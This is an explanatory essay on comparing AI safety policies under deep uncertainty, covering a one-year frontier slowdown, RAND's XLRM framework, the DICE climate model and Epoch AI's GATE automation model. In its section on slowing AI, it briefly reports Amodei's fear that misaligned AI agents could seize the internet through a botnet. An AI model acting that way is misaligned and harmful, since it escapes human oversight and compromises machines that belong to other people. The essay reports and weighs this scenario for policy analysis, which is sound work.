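# Modelling Long-Term AI Development and Comparing Safety Policies under Deep Uncertainty

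## The problem: choosing AI policies before their effects can be known

Long-term AI policy modelling uses mathematical models to compare policies on artificial intelligence (AI) whose effects will take years or decades to appear. A typical model links money and computing power to what AI systems can do, those capabilities to economic gains and dangers, and these in turn to a measure of human welfare. An analyst changes a policy in the model, such as a limit on the speed of development or a budget for safety research, and compares the results. Most of the tools come from climate economics and long-range planning, where governments also had to choose before the evidence was available. The obstacle in all these fields is deep uncertainty, which means that the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible courses are, or how to value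 the outcomes.

### Slowing AI by a year

Suppose a government is deciding whether to slow frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, by one year. Each new level of capability would arrive a year later than at full speed. Here, "full speed" means the path companies would follow if they were unregulated and divided their computing power as usual.

Politicians in the United States face something close to this choice. Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, a leading developer, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Developers would have to spend that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A House bill would go further and stop the training of any system that takes 10²⁵ or more computing operations until a new federal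 department had its full staff and its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, so nobody can say in advance how long the pause would last. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three other serious proposals in Congress that December, all of which would let a regulator block dangerous models. The arrangement in place at that point was a voluntary accord between the president and the companies, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

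To choose well, the government would have to know how fast AI would advance without intervention and at what point it would become dangerous. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. If he is right, a year's delay would be very valuable. If the danger is fifteen years away, researchers would spend the extra year studying systems too weak for them to learn much from. Amodei makes this objection to the 2023 pause proposals.

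The government would also need to know how much a year of safety research would achieve, and informed people sharply disagree about this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that even the best practice Anthropic aims for is "woefully inadequate". The government would also have to judge whether a slowdown would let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei says a slowdown must not allow this. The outcome depends on the size of the lead, whether Chinese developers slow down too, and how well export controls on chips hold.

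Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who shares that belief also has to count the patients who would die because a one-year delay postponed those cures.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

An insurer who covers a hundred thousand drivers cannot tell which of them will crash, but can estimate from past claims how many will. Economists call this risk. Frank Knight contrasted risk with uncertainty in 1921. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) summarises him as reserving "uncertainty" for unknown factors that quantifiable probabilities describe poorly.

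Lempert and his co-authors worked at RAND, an American policy research institute, and they needed a stronger term. They took the adjective "deep" from a 2001 talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about the position of climate policymakers, and supplied the definition themselves. By that definition, uncertainty is deep when at least one of the following is unknown to the analysts or in dispute among the people who have to decide:

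- the appropriate models of how the system's variables interact
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models
- how to value the alternative outcomes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, now uses almost the same wording (*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, 2024).

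The definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance. Amodei and Mowshowitz may each be sure of their view of safety work, but a government that has to listen to both and has no test that would settle their disagreement is still deeply uncertain.

The problem also remains one of uncertainty rather than risk when someone states a probability. AP cites Amodei's 2025 estimate that there is a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". That figure is a personal judgment, since there are no earlier AI transitions to base it on, and other forecasters give very different ones. Even an exact figure would not settle whether to slow down. The government needs to know how much the slowdown would change the probability, which requires one estimate for full speed and another for a year slower.

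Disagreements about parameters, structure and values are worth separating because they would be resolved in different ways. When people disagree about a parameter, they accept the same equation but dispute a number in it. For example, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, report that the computing power used to train AI models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. People can disagree about the true figure within that range, and more data will narrow the disagreement.

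A model's structure is its choice of equations. The classic dispute over structure concerned World3, the computer model behind the *Limits to Growth* study of the early 1970s. It traced population, industry, food, resources and pollution, and its simulations tended to end in collapse. Economists objected that the model had no prices. In a real market, a scarce resource becomes expensive, so people use less of it or find a substitute. Adding that feedback loop could reverse the model's result, and refining the existing numbers would not have revealed that the loop was missing. The comparable loop in AI is that AI systems speed up AI research. Models with and without this loop can both fit the past decade and then diverge within a few years.

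Research cannot settle disagreements about values. Two officials could agree on every number and equation and still disagree about whether to delay a cure for people who are ill now in order to reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

### The XLRM scheme

Before calculating anything, Lempert and colleagues sort the parts of such a problem into four groups: external uncertainties (X), policy levers (L), the relationships that connect these to outcomes (R), and the measures people use to judge those outcomes (M). In their worked example, they studied which near-term policies would secure both economic growth and a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. The table compares some of their entries with a version for the one-year slowdown.

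| | Meaning | Sustainable growth (Lempert and colleagues) | One-year AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | What the decision-maker does not control | Growth rates; how fast innovation cuts pollution per unit of output; resilience of the environment; abilities of future decision-makers | Pace of AI at full speed; capability level at which danger begins; yield of safety research; rivals' willingness to slow; the next government's conduct |
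| **L** | What the decision-maker can set | Policies to cut pollution per unit of output faster; near-term milestones; permission to relax them | Start and length of the slowdown; size of training run it covers; exemptions for safety research |
| **R** | How levers and uncertainties produce results | Equations of a simulation model called Wonderland | Computing power to capability; capability to income and to danger; safety research to danger; policy to rivals' pace |
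| **M** | How people rank the results | Output per head, length of life and environmental quality, under several weightings | Probability of catastrophe; cures and income delayed; lead over rivals |

A future is one complete setting of X combined with one choice of R. The analyst can assess how each combination of levers would perform in that future, then repeat this for other futures.

Whether a factor is an exogenous uncertainty (X) or a policy lever (L) depends on who is deciding. The pace of Chinese laboratories is an X for the American government, but partly an L for negotiators of a treaty between the two countries. Similarly, a laboratory chooses how much computing power to devote to safety research, while a government without authority over that choice has to treat it as given. Many arguments about slowing AI go wrong because one side is talking about what a single country could do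 and the other about what all countries could do together.

The scheme also shows what kind of claim a person is making. "China would simply catch up" concerns X and R, and evidence bears on it. "A year of lost cures is too high a price" is mostly about M. People can easily respond to the second claim with evidence about the first.

### Predict, then act

The standard way to use a model for a decision is what Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act". The analyst lists the options, predicts the possible consequences of each, gives every consequence a probability and a value, multiplies and adds, and recommends the option with the best average. For the slowdown the rule fits on one line. Let p be the probability of catastrophe at full speed and q the probability with a year's delay, D the damage a catastrophe would do, and C the cost of the delay. The government should slow down if

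(p − q) × D > C.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule and are not estimates. Suppose a one-year slowdown loses one year of AI's benefits and a catastrophe loses the equivalent of 100 years. One adviser thinks that safety research during the slowdown would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8. By her figures, the slowdown prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 years of benefits, which is more than the one year lost to delay, so the government should slow down. A second adviser thinks that careless rivals would take the lead and raise the probability from 10 per cent to 11. By his figures, the slowdown would do harm even if it delayed no benefits.

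The textbook remedy is to average the two views. If the government gives the first adviser's view a weight w, the expected gain is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1, which exceeds the cost only when w is above two-thirds. The decision then depends on whether the first adviser is more than twice as likely to be right as the second, and there is no record to estimate this from. A third adviser might accept all the first one's probabilities but value a catastrophe at 40 instead of 100. The gain would then fall to 0.8, which is below the cost, so the advice would change again.

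This is awkward for a single decision-maker, and it tends to stop the process altogether when there are several, because they cannot agree on the assumptions the calculation starts from. Lempert and colleagues expect contending parties to pick the probabilities that favour the policy they already want, and where data support a wide range of futures, nobody can show that they are wrong. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* adds that the method rewards advisers for sounding more confident than their evidence allows. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) says that, as a result, people often do nothing or take steps that make the long-term outlook worse.

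Predict-then-act still has a serious defence. Lempert and colleagues grant that it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. A minister who refuses to name a value for w still has to decide whether to slow AI down, and in the example above either choice implies a view about whether w is above or below two-thirds. Refusing to state probabilities may therefore only hide the ones the minister is acting on.

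Climate scientists argued over whether to assign probabilities to the emissions scenarios that the IPCC published in 2000. Critics wanted to know which scenarios were most likely. The scenarios' makers refused to say, arguing that any probability would mislead because societies and technologies react to what people expect of them. The critics were right that users need some way to rank futures, but a committee pressed for probabilities won't necessarily produce informative ones. The problem with predict-then-act is its order more than its logic, because it requires people to agree on the facts before it helps them choose an action. People who disagree about the facts can sometimes still agree on what to do. Robust decision making, which RAND built on this idea, looks for policies that do acceptably well whichever side turns out to be right.

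### What long horizons add

Small differences in growth rates compound. Kolt and colleagues give a range for growth in training compute of between four and five times a year. After one year, the higher path is 1.25 times the lower. After five years the ratio is about 3, and after ten it is above 9. This spread comes from a single, comparatively well-measured trend and assumes that the trend continues, which it may not. A model of AI policy multiplies the spread by several quantities that people know far less well.

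Some results cannot be undone, which changes the value of waiting for evidence. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with pandemics, where closing a border does the most good early, when officials know least, and may do nothing once the disease has spread. Similarly, by the time anyone properly understands what an AI system can do, it may be too late to intervene. This is often a reason to act early, but not necessarily to choose the slowdown. Slowing down can also do irreversible harm, since a country that lets a rival take the lead may not get it back, and patients who die during the year's delay cannot be saved later.

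The third difficulty is that policy affects the outcome the analyst is trying to predict. Amodei objects to describing AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He is surely right, and this makes prediction harder. Companies that expect a slowdown next spring may rush to finish their largest training runs this winter. People frightened by a forecast may spend enough on safety to prevent what it predicted. Critics of World3 made a similar point when they complained that the model allowed for too little human foresight. Analysts forecasting AI risk therefore also have to predict how others will react to the forecast, including future governments.

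Lempert and colleagues had in mind decisions that depend on events thirty or more years ahead, while the AI debate often concerns the next two or three years. But for a modeller, a horizon is long if the system will by then differ greatly from anything on record, and AI can change that much within a few years because its main input quadruples every year.

### From climate to AI

RAND had learned early how badly experts predict. In 1964 T. J. Gordon and Olaf Helmer published the forecasts of a panel they had questioned over several rounds. Lempert and colleagues count eight specific projections for 2000, including mining on the Moon and control of regional weather, and find that seven did not happen as the panel had imagined. World3 followed in the 1970s and drew the criticism already described.

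Climate policy continued to face this problem, since power stations built today will emit for decades and the oceans take decades to warm. Economists and climate scientists built integrated assessment models, which link the economy and the climate so that policies can be compared. They usually handled uncertainty by asking experts for probabilities and running those through the model. In 1993, Steven Bankes at RAND proposed an alternative called exploratory modelling, in which researchers run a model many times under different guesses and study the results of each without treating any of them as the forecast. The 2003 study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes applied this method to a century of growth and pollution. The study was a demonstration and explicitly made no policy recommendations. Later practical uses included water management in the Colorado River Basin, flood planning in New Zealand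 and a review of Costa Rica's climate pledge.

AI policy researchers took up these ideas late, mostly since 2025. Kolt and colleagues brought the concept of deep uncertainty to AI governance that year, and *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites both RAND's method and the main handbook on decisions under deep uncertainty. Kolt and colleagues recommend early action, rules that change as information arrives, and risk thresholds suited to systems in which failures can cascade. Their qualitative argument gives a minister good reasons not to wait for certainty, but no equation for comparing a one-year slowdown with a two-year one, or with none.

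## How climate economists join causes and outcomes in one model

Around 1990 the American economist William Nordhaus built DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which became the most widely used integrated assessment model of climate change. It compares the cost of cutting carbon emissions now with the damage avoided later, and treats the world as one economy producing one good. The model is short enough for a patient reader to read in full. In *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2017) counted 12 behavioural equations and about 240 lines of code in the version of that time.

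*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version. Most of the constants below come from the earlier working paper (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023).

### From output to temperature and back

The model moves forward in steps of five years, starting in 2020. Production comes first:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is gross output, K is the stock of capital such as machines and buildings, L is the labour force and A is productivity. One per cent more capital raises output by about 0.3 per cent. The modellers set the paths of population and productivity in advance, so no climate policy can change them.

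Output causes emissions:

E = σ × Y × (1 − μ)

Here σ is the carbon intensity of the economy, about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide per thousand dollars of output in 2020, and it falls by 1.5 per cent a year at first even without new policy. The policy lever is μ, the share of emissions that policy removes. It stood at about 5 per cent in 2020. (The full equations add land use and other greenhouse gases.)

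The carbon dioxide then enters four notional reservoirs that drain at different speeds, and their sum gives the amount in the air. Oceans and land absorb a smaller share as emissions accumulate. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of carbon-cycle models in which 30 per cent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70 per cent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes.

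Carbon in the air traps heat. The extra heating F, in watts per square metre, is

F = 3.93 × log₂(M / 588)

where M is the carbon in the atmosphere in billions of tonnes and 588 is the figure for the eighteenth century. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of M adds the same 3.93 watts. Two further equations turn heating into temperature, one with a lag of about four years and one with a lag of more than two centuries. A doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the surface by 3°C.

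Warming destroys a share Ω of output, and cutting emissions uses up another share Λ:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Λ = θ₁ × μ^2.6

T is the warming since 1765. At 3°C the loss is 3.1 per cent of output, and at 4.5°C it is 7 per cent. The cost of removing all emissions, θ₁, was 10.9 per cent of output in 2020 and falls to 2.7 per cent by 2100 as clean technology gets cheaper. The first cuts are cheap because the exponent is 2.6. Removing half of emissions in 2020 would have cost about 1.8 per cent of output.

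What people can actually use is the remainder:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y

They consume part of Q and invest the rest, which becomes part of the next period's capital. In a hotter world they invest less, so they are poorer in the next period and emit slightly less.

### What the optimiser chooses

A computer program searches for the best values of two quantities in each period: how much of Q to invest and how large to make μ. Everything else follows from the equations. "Best" means the highest total welfare, which DICE defines as the sum over all periods of

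population × utility of consumption per person × discount factor.

Utility rises with consumption at a diminishing rate, so an extra dollar adds more utility when people are poor. The discount factor gives later periods less weight.

The solver assumes perfect foresight, a simplification that *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* acknowledges in its own use of DICE. Nobody in the model learns anything new, whereas a real government faces deep uncertainty.

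Barrage and Nordhaus project 3.6°C of warming by 2100 if current policies continue. The optimal path removes 39 per cent of emissions by 2050 and 84 per cent by 2100, and holds warming to 2.6°C. It is worth about $120 trillion more than current policy in present value, while a path that keeps warming below 2°C is worth $107 trillion more. The optimal path is therefore only very slightly better than the 2°C path, by less than 0.2 per cent of the total present value. The 2°C target passes the cost-benefit test if the discount rate drops to 2 per cent or the damage estimate triples. All these runs assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic.

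### One extra tonne

DICE's most influential output is the social cost of carbon, the present value of the consumption people lose because of one additional tonne of carbon dioxide. An analyst could calculate it by running the model twice, once with an extra tonne in a given year, and comparing the two paths of consumption, but in practice the solver gives it directly. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes it as the welfare effect of one more tonne of emissions divided by the welfare effect of one more dollar of capital.

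A rough calculation shows where the cost comes from. It uses the constants above but round numbers for the state of the world, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide contains 0.27 tonnes of carbon. After a century, about 30 per cent of that carbon, or 0.08 tonnes, is still in the air, alongside roughly 880 billion tonnes of other carbon. Under the heating and temperature equations, it warms the planet by 0.4 trillionths of a degree. At 2°C of warming, damages rise at a rate of 1.4 per cent of output per degree. With output of $130 trillion a year, the extra tonne therefore costs about 70 cents a year.

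The seventy-cent loss recurs every year for a very long time and grows as the economy and the temperature rise. Barrage and Nordhaus discount these losses and add them up, which gives $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 under current policies. On the optimal path the figure is $50, because the world stays cooler and an extra tonne then does less harm. Lowering only the discount rate, from 5 per cent a year to 1 per cent, raises the estimate from $32 to $485.

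A government can use the same number to decide how far to cut emissions. A cut is worth making if avoiding a tonne costs less than the harm that tonne would do, and on the optimal path the last tonne avoided costs as much as the harm. In theory, a carbon tax set at the social cost of carbon would lead companies to cut emissions by the same amount.

### Two families of climate model

DICE is a cost-benefit model, like FUND and PAGE, two others that American agencies have used. These models measure both climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions in money, so they can calculate how much to cut emissions, but they leave out almost everything about how to do it.

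In *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, Weyant (2017) calls the other family detailed process models. They represent specific ways of cutting emissions and specific climate impacts, but don't necessarily combine the impacts into one measure of damage. According to Nordhaus, the largest models have as many as half a million variables. Researchers typically choose a target, such as limiting warming to 2°C, and use a detailed model to build scenarios of how the world could meet it and at what cost.

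The model families overlap. Barrage and Nordhaus took the cost of eliminating the last emissions, a median of $515 a tonne in 2050, from a comparison of detailed models. DICE can also run with a limit set from outside the model, as in *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*. The solver then looks for the cheapest way to stay under that limit. The results depend much less on the damage function, but somebody still has to judge how much harm is tolerable to choose the limit.

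### Pindyck's objection

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks governments should not use models like DICE to set policy. He mainly criticises the damage function. In *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013), he wrote that most such functions are "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". No economic theory implies that damage should rise with the square of temperature, and nobody has observed an economy going through 5°C of warming. Modellers picked curves that gave losses of 1 or 2 per cent at 2°C because those losses sounded reasonable, and sometimes cited the IPCC, which had taken its figures from a survey of several models of the same kind.

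He also thought warming might slow economic growth rather than just reduce each year's output. One study of 136 countries over 50 years suggested the same, and the losses from slower growth compound.

The shape of the curve matters most at high levels of warming, for which there is no evidence. DICE's square law gives a loss of 3.1 per cent at 3°C and 12.5 per cent at 6°C. A cubic curve through the same 3°C point gives 25 per cent at 6°C. The economist Martin Weitzman, whose proposal Cai describes, wanted a curve that reached 50 per cent at 6°C. We cannot tell from observations of mild warming which curve is right. Pindyck considers this a fatal flaw in the models, because he thinks that the small chance of a catastrophe is the main reason for strict climate policy and that the models are of no use in assessing it.

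This is the basis for the charge of false precision. In the late 2000s, Nordhaus's assumptions gave a social cost of carbon of around $20 or less, while those of the British economist Nicholas Stern gave more than $200. Pindyck argues that each would have reached the other's figure if he had used the other's inputs. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he compares the authority of these models to that of the *Limits to Growth* simulations, which people trusted partly because they ran on a computer. He thinks putting probability distributions on the inputs does not help. He had tried three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and they implied very different values for avoiding that warming.

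Pindyck favours cutting emissions as insurance. He proposes that experts state plausible probabilities and sizes for a catastrophe, then use simple, transparent arithmetic to work out how much it is worth paying to avoid one.

In *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017), Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock answer from the point of view of an official who has to produce a number. They describe how an American agency wrote fuel economy rules in 2006 that assigned no value to lower carbon emissions because, it said, the value was too uncertain. A federal appeals court sent the rules back in 2008, observing that the value was "certainly not zero". The government then ran DICE, FUND and PAGE a combined 150,000 times for each of three discount rates and published the averages, which it updated in later years. In an earlier discussion paper, *The Role of Integrated Assessment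 Models in Climate Policy* (2015), the two compared five alternatives, including expert judgment, and preferred the models. Experts who name a price also have some model in their heads, whereas a critic can find the 0.003467 in a written model and change it. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them right, and Pindyck complained that users forget this.

Evidence on damages has improved since Pindyck wrote. Of the 3.1 per cent loss at 3°C in DICE-2023, 1.6 points come from published damage studies, 1 point from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 from what Barrage and Nordhaus call a judgmental adjustment. The total is almost double the 2016 figure. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) updated the damage functions, along with the climate and discounting parts of the calculation, and estimated the cost at $185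 a tonne, with a range from $44 to $413. The central estimate was 3.6 times the official American figure of the time. Pindyck's phrase "completely made up" is now too harsh for moderate warming, but his objection still largely holds for catastrophe. An alternative that Barrage and Nordhaus also test puts the loss at 3°C at 9 per cent, and they warn against using their own curve above 4°C.

Modellers have tried to fill that gap. Cai describes a version of DICE in which the climate can tip irreversibly into a worse state, with a probability in each period of

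1 − exp(−λ × (T − T₀))

once warming T passes a threshold T₀. With five tipping points that affect one another, the initial social cost of carbon rises almost eightfold. That figure is an illustration, since somebody has to supply λ for events that have not yet happened.

A last defence of these models is that they are for comparing policies, which Nordhaus lists among their main uses, and not for predicting the future. This defence works for some errors. If DICE overstates population growth, it does so under every policy, and the ranking of policies may still be correct. An error in the damage function is different because the benefit of a climate policy is the damage it avoids. If the damage curve is too flat, the model will undervalue every strict policy relative to every lax one.

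### What carries over to AI

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026), an August preprint, adds AI to DICE-2023. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, it adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 under current climate policy. If its effect on growth resembles that of the Industrial Revolution, it adds 0.8°C. The climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the second. The equations include AI's effects on output, emissions and adaptation to climate change, but don't treat AI as a danger in its own right.

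A modeller studying that danger has to borrow the structure of DICE and replace its contents. The structure easily fits the causal chain from investment through capability to income and danger, as well as the feedback in which income pays for more computing power. The length of a slowdown can replace μ. Like μ, it has a cost that the modeller can write down next to its benefit, so people who disagree about a policy can at least identify the equation they dispute.

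DICE takes productivity growth as given, which is tolerable in a model of climate change. This part of the structure needs rebuilding for a model of AI, which has to explain technical progress because AI itself may speed it up.

The larger difference is in the middle of the causal chain. DICE links emissions to temperature using physics that scientists have measured and can check against the historical climate. The uncertainty is still considerable, with an IPCC likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. But that range is narrow enough to be useful, and people who disagree sharply about climate policy can use the same equations. AI has measured trends near the start of its chain, such as the growth of training compute that Kolt and colleagues report. No measured law connects a level of capability to a probability of disaster, so modellers have to estimate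 that link by judgment, much as they did the damage function in the models Pindyck criticized.

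## Modelling AI development and its economic effects

In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), an integrated assessment model of AI automation. *GATE* (2025) sets out the model's equations. "Endogenous" means that these equations determine progress in AI.

The model is a feedback loop. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks that make up human work, and companies can run more copies of it. This raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

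### From money to effective compute

Effective compute C is

C = Q × S

where Q is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. If S reaches 2, every chip does the work of two. Each year C changes by

g × C − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

Here g is the growth rate of S, so better software improves all existing chips at once. The 0.3 is the share of hardware that fails or becomes obsolete in a year. I is the money that ends up as new chips, and H is the number of operations that one dollar's worth of chips can perform in a year. Better chip designs raise H, but this affects only newly bought chips.

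Software research determines g:

g = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

R is annual spending on software research and θ is a constant that fits the equation to current growth. Epoch's calibration uses λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32, with software efficiency initially growing by 70 per cent a year. Doubling the research budget raises that rate by only a tenth, to about 77 per cent. Each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about a fifth, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Hardware efficiency follows an equation of the same form. Both growth rates also fall towards zero as efficiency nears a ceiling, and Epoch describes its ceiling for software as "highly speculative".

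Buying chips quickly costs extra, since a new chip factory takes about two years to build. If x is the number of chips added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the normal price by

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

Adding 10 per cent to the stock costs about a third more than the normal price. Adding 100 per cent costs ten times the normal price, whereas expanding ordinary capital such as buildings at that rate costs one and a half times the normal price. Heat ultimately limits usable computing power to about 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, at which point chips would use about 1 per cent of the Earth's annual energy budget.

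### From effective compute to automated work

GATE arranges all work tasks in a line from the easiest to the hardest for AI. It starts with AI able to do 10 per cent of them. With the default settings, the share f then rises roughly as

f = 0.1 + 0.15 × (log₁₀ M − 30.5)

where M is the capability of the best AI system, measured in effective operations. Nothing happens until M reaches about 10³⁰·⁵. After that, every tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points, until AI can do everything at 10³⁶·⁵.

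Capability depends mainly on the largest training run, but a company can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. By default, a hundredfold increase in running time raises capability as much as a tenfold increase in training, up to a limit of about 300 times the training run. Automation therefore starts to rise rapidly once a training run reaches about 10²⁸ effective operations, 200 times the largest run that Epoch assumes for early 2025.

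The number of "digital workers" on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to replace one person. That amount is about 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10²⁴ for the hardest. Epoch estimates that the world had 10²⁸ effective operations a year available for running AI at the start of 2025. That would have been enough for only ten thousand digital workers on the hardest tasks, even if AI had been able to do them. Training AI widens the range of tasks it can do, running it supplies the digital workers, and both use the same stock of chips.

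### From automated work to output

Output Y is

Y = A × J^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital, A is a constant and J is the combined labour of people and AI. (Users can add land or natural resources as a fixed third input.) The model combines labour across tasks with

J = (average of Jᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

Jᵢ is the number of human and digital workers on task i. Because ρ is negative, tasks depend on one another, and a shortage of labour in one holds back the whole economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

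An extreme case shows how strong this effect is. Suppose AI supplied unlimited labour for some tasks and none for the rest, while ordinary capital stayed the same. If AI took over 30 per cent of tasks, output would rise by 80 per cent if the displaced workers all moved to the remaining tasks, and by 43 per cent if they stayed idle. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, output would rise 45-fold if they moved and tenfold if they stayed idle. Most of the gain comes late in the process of automation, when few bottlenecks remain.

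These gains are one-off, so the growth rate depends on how quickly they arrive. A gain of 80 per cent over three years means growth of more than 20 per cent a year, while the same gain over twenty years adds about 3 per cent a year.

The pace depends on an imaginary planner who runs the world economy and maximises

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

This is total human welfare over time, much as in DICE. Here c is consumption per person, the discount rate β is 5 per cent, population growth n is 0.25 per cent a year, and η = 1.45 determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and assigns computing power and workers to tasks. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance exactly how capable AI will become.

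### What the simulations show

With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23 per cent in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, consider this extremely unlikely. They are more interested in how soon growth accelerates. Growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, and it exceeds 30 per cent, their threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do 50 to 70 per cent.

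The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 per cent of world output. For comparison, Epoch estimated actual spending on AI computing in 2024 at about $200 billion. The planner gives up a great deal of consumption to reach full automation sooner, because much of the roughly $50 trillion that the world pays its workers each year would then go to AI.

Epoch built two add-ons that make the planner more cautious, one of which represents research spillovers. A company that makes a discovery captures only part of its value because competitors learn from it, so companies do less research than would be best for society. With this add-on, the planner undervalues research by a factor that users can set between 2 and 20, and never corrects its estimate, even when research pays off better than expected.

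The other add-on introduces uncertainty about automation. The planner might think, for example, that there is a 50 per cent chance AI will never do more than 30 per cent of tasks. It drops that theory as soon as AI passes 30 per cent. But the pessimistic theory is always false, because Epoch requires the true automation curve to reach 100 per cent. The add-on can therefore show how doubt delays investment, but not what would happen if automation did stop short of 100 per cent.

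Potlogea and Ho ran both add-ons together with a third change that stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation. The research add-on hardly changed modelled investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty as well reduced it from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, which is far above actual spending.

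The model's parameters are not ranked by importance, but the equations and Epoch's suggested ranges give a good idea of which matter most. The examples in the table come from those equations.

| Setting | Default | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation | 10³⁶·⁵ | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ | Full automation is between 7 and 15 tenfold increases away from the largest training run of early 2025 |
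| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks multiplies output by 1.7 at one end, 3.1 by default and 15 at the other end |
| Exponent for chip adjustment costs | 4 | 3 to 5 | Adding 100 per cent to the chip stock in a year costs 4, 10 or 24 times the normal price |

The compute requirement is the weakest of these numbers, yet it largely determines when everything else happens. Epoch took it from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates on biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin complain that the shape of the curve from compute to automation has no real justification either. They also object to using one value of ρ for every pair of tasks, which requires a modeller to know, for example, how easily hedge trimming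 can substitute for bus driving. Both put the odds of growth exceeding 20 per cent in 2027 at around one in a thousand.

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists GATE's forecast of added growth of 30 per cent beside forecasts of 0.29 per cent from researchers at the European Central Bank and 0.25 to 0.6 per cent from the OECD. Much of this gap of about a hundredfold probably comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, since GATE assumes AI will eventually do all work.

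Potlogea and Ho argue that people who are confident explosive growth is impossible should take GATE as evidence against their view. They point out that whenever they add a bottleneck to make the model's results less extreme, they have to ask whether they are forcing the answer they want. This is a reasonable worry, but the investment result weakens their case because it is far too high, and it is one of the few outputs that can already be compared with reality. They offer several explanations for the mismatch, including some in which investors are right and the model is wrong, but admit that they cannot identify the main cause. Epoch AI warns in GATE's documentation that the outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and that some strange results may come from the solver failing to find the best plan.

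### When AI speeds up AI research

Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI could go from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it, or far more. They give a larger role to AI systems that do AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model became the reference point for this work. It starts from an estimate of the effective compute needed for full automation and divides AI research into many tasks, which AI automates one by one. Each automated task adds to the total research effort, so software improves faster and AI can automate the next tasks sooner.

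*AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) is only partly right that GATE works the same way, because GATE measures research effort in dollars. In GATE, AI speeds up research by making the world richer, so the planner can spend more on it. Research spending would have to grow almost fivefold every year to keep software efficiency growing at its initial 70 per cent a year. Potlogea and Ho say that software improving by several orders of magnitude in one year would require the whole economy to grow by something like 1,000 per cent, so in practice GATE rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

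The equation for g shows what is at stake. Suppose that AI does all the software research and that better software allows proportionally more AI researchers to run on the same chips. R then rises in step with S, and g becomes proportional to

S^(λ − φ)

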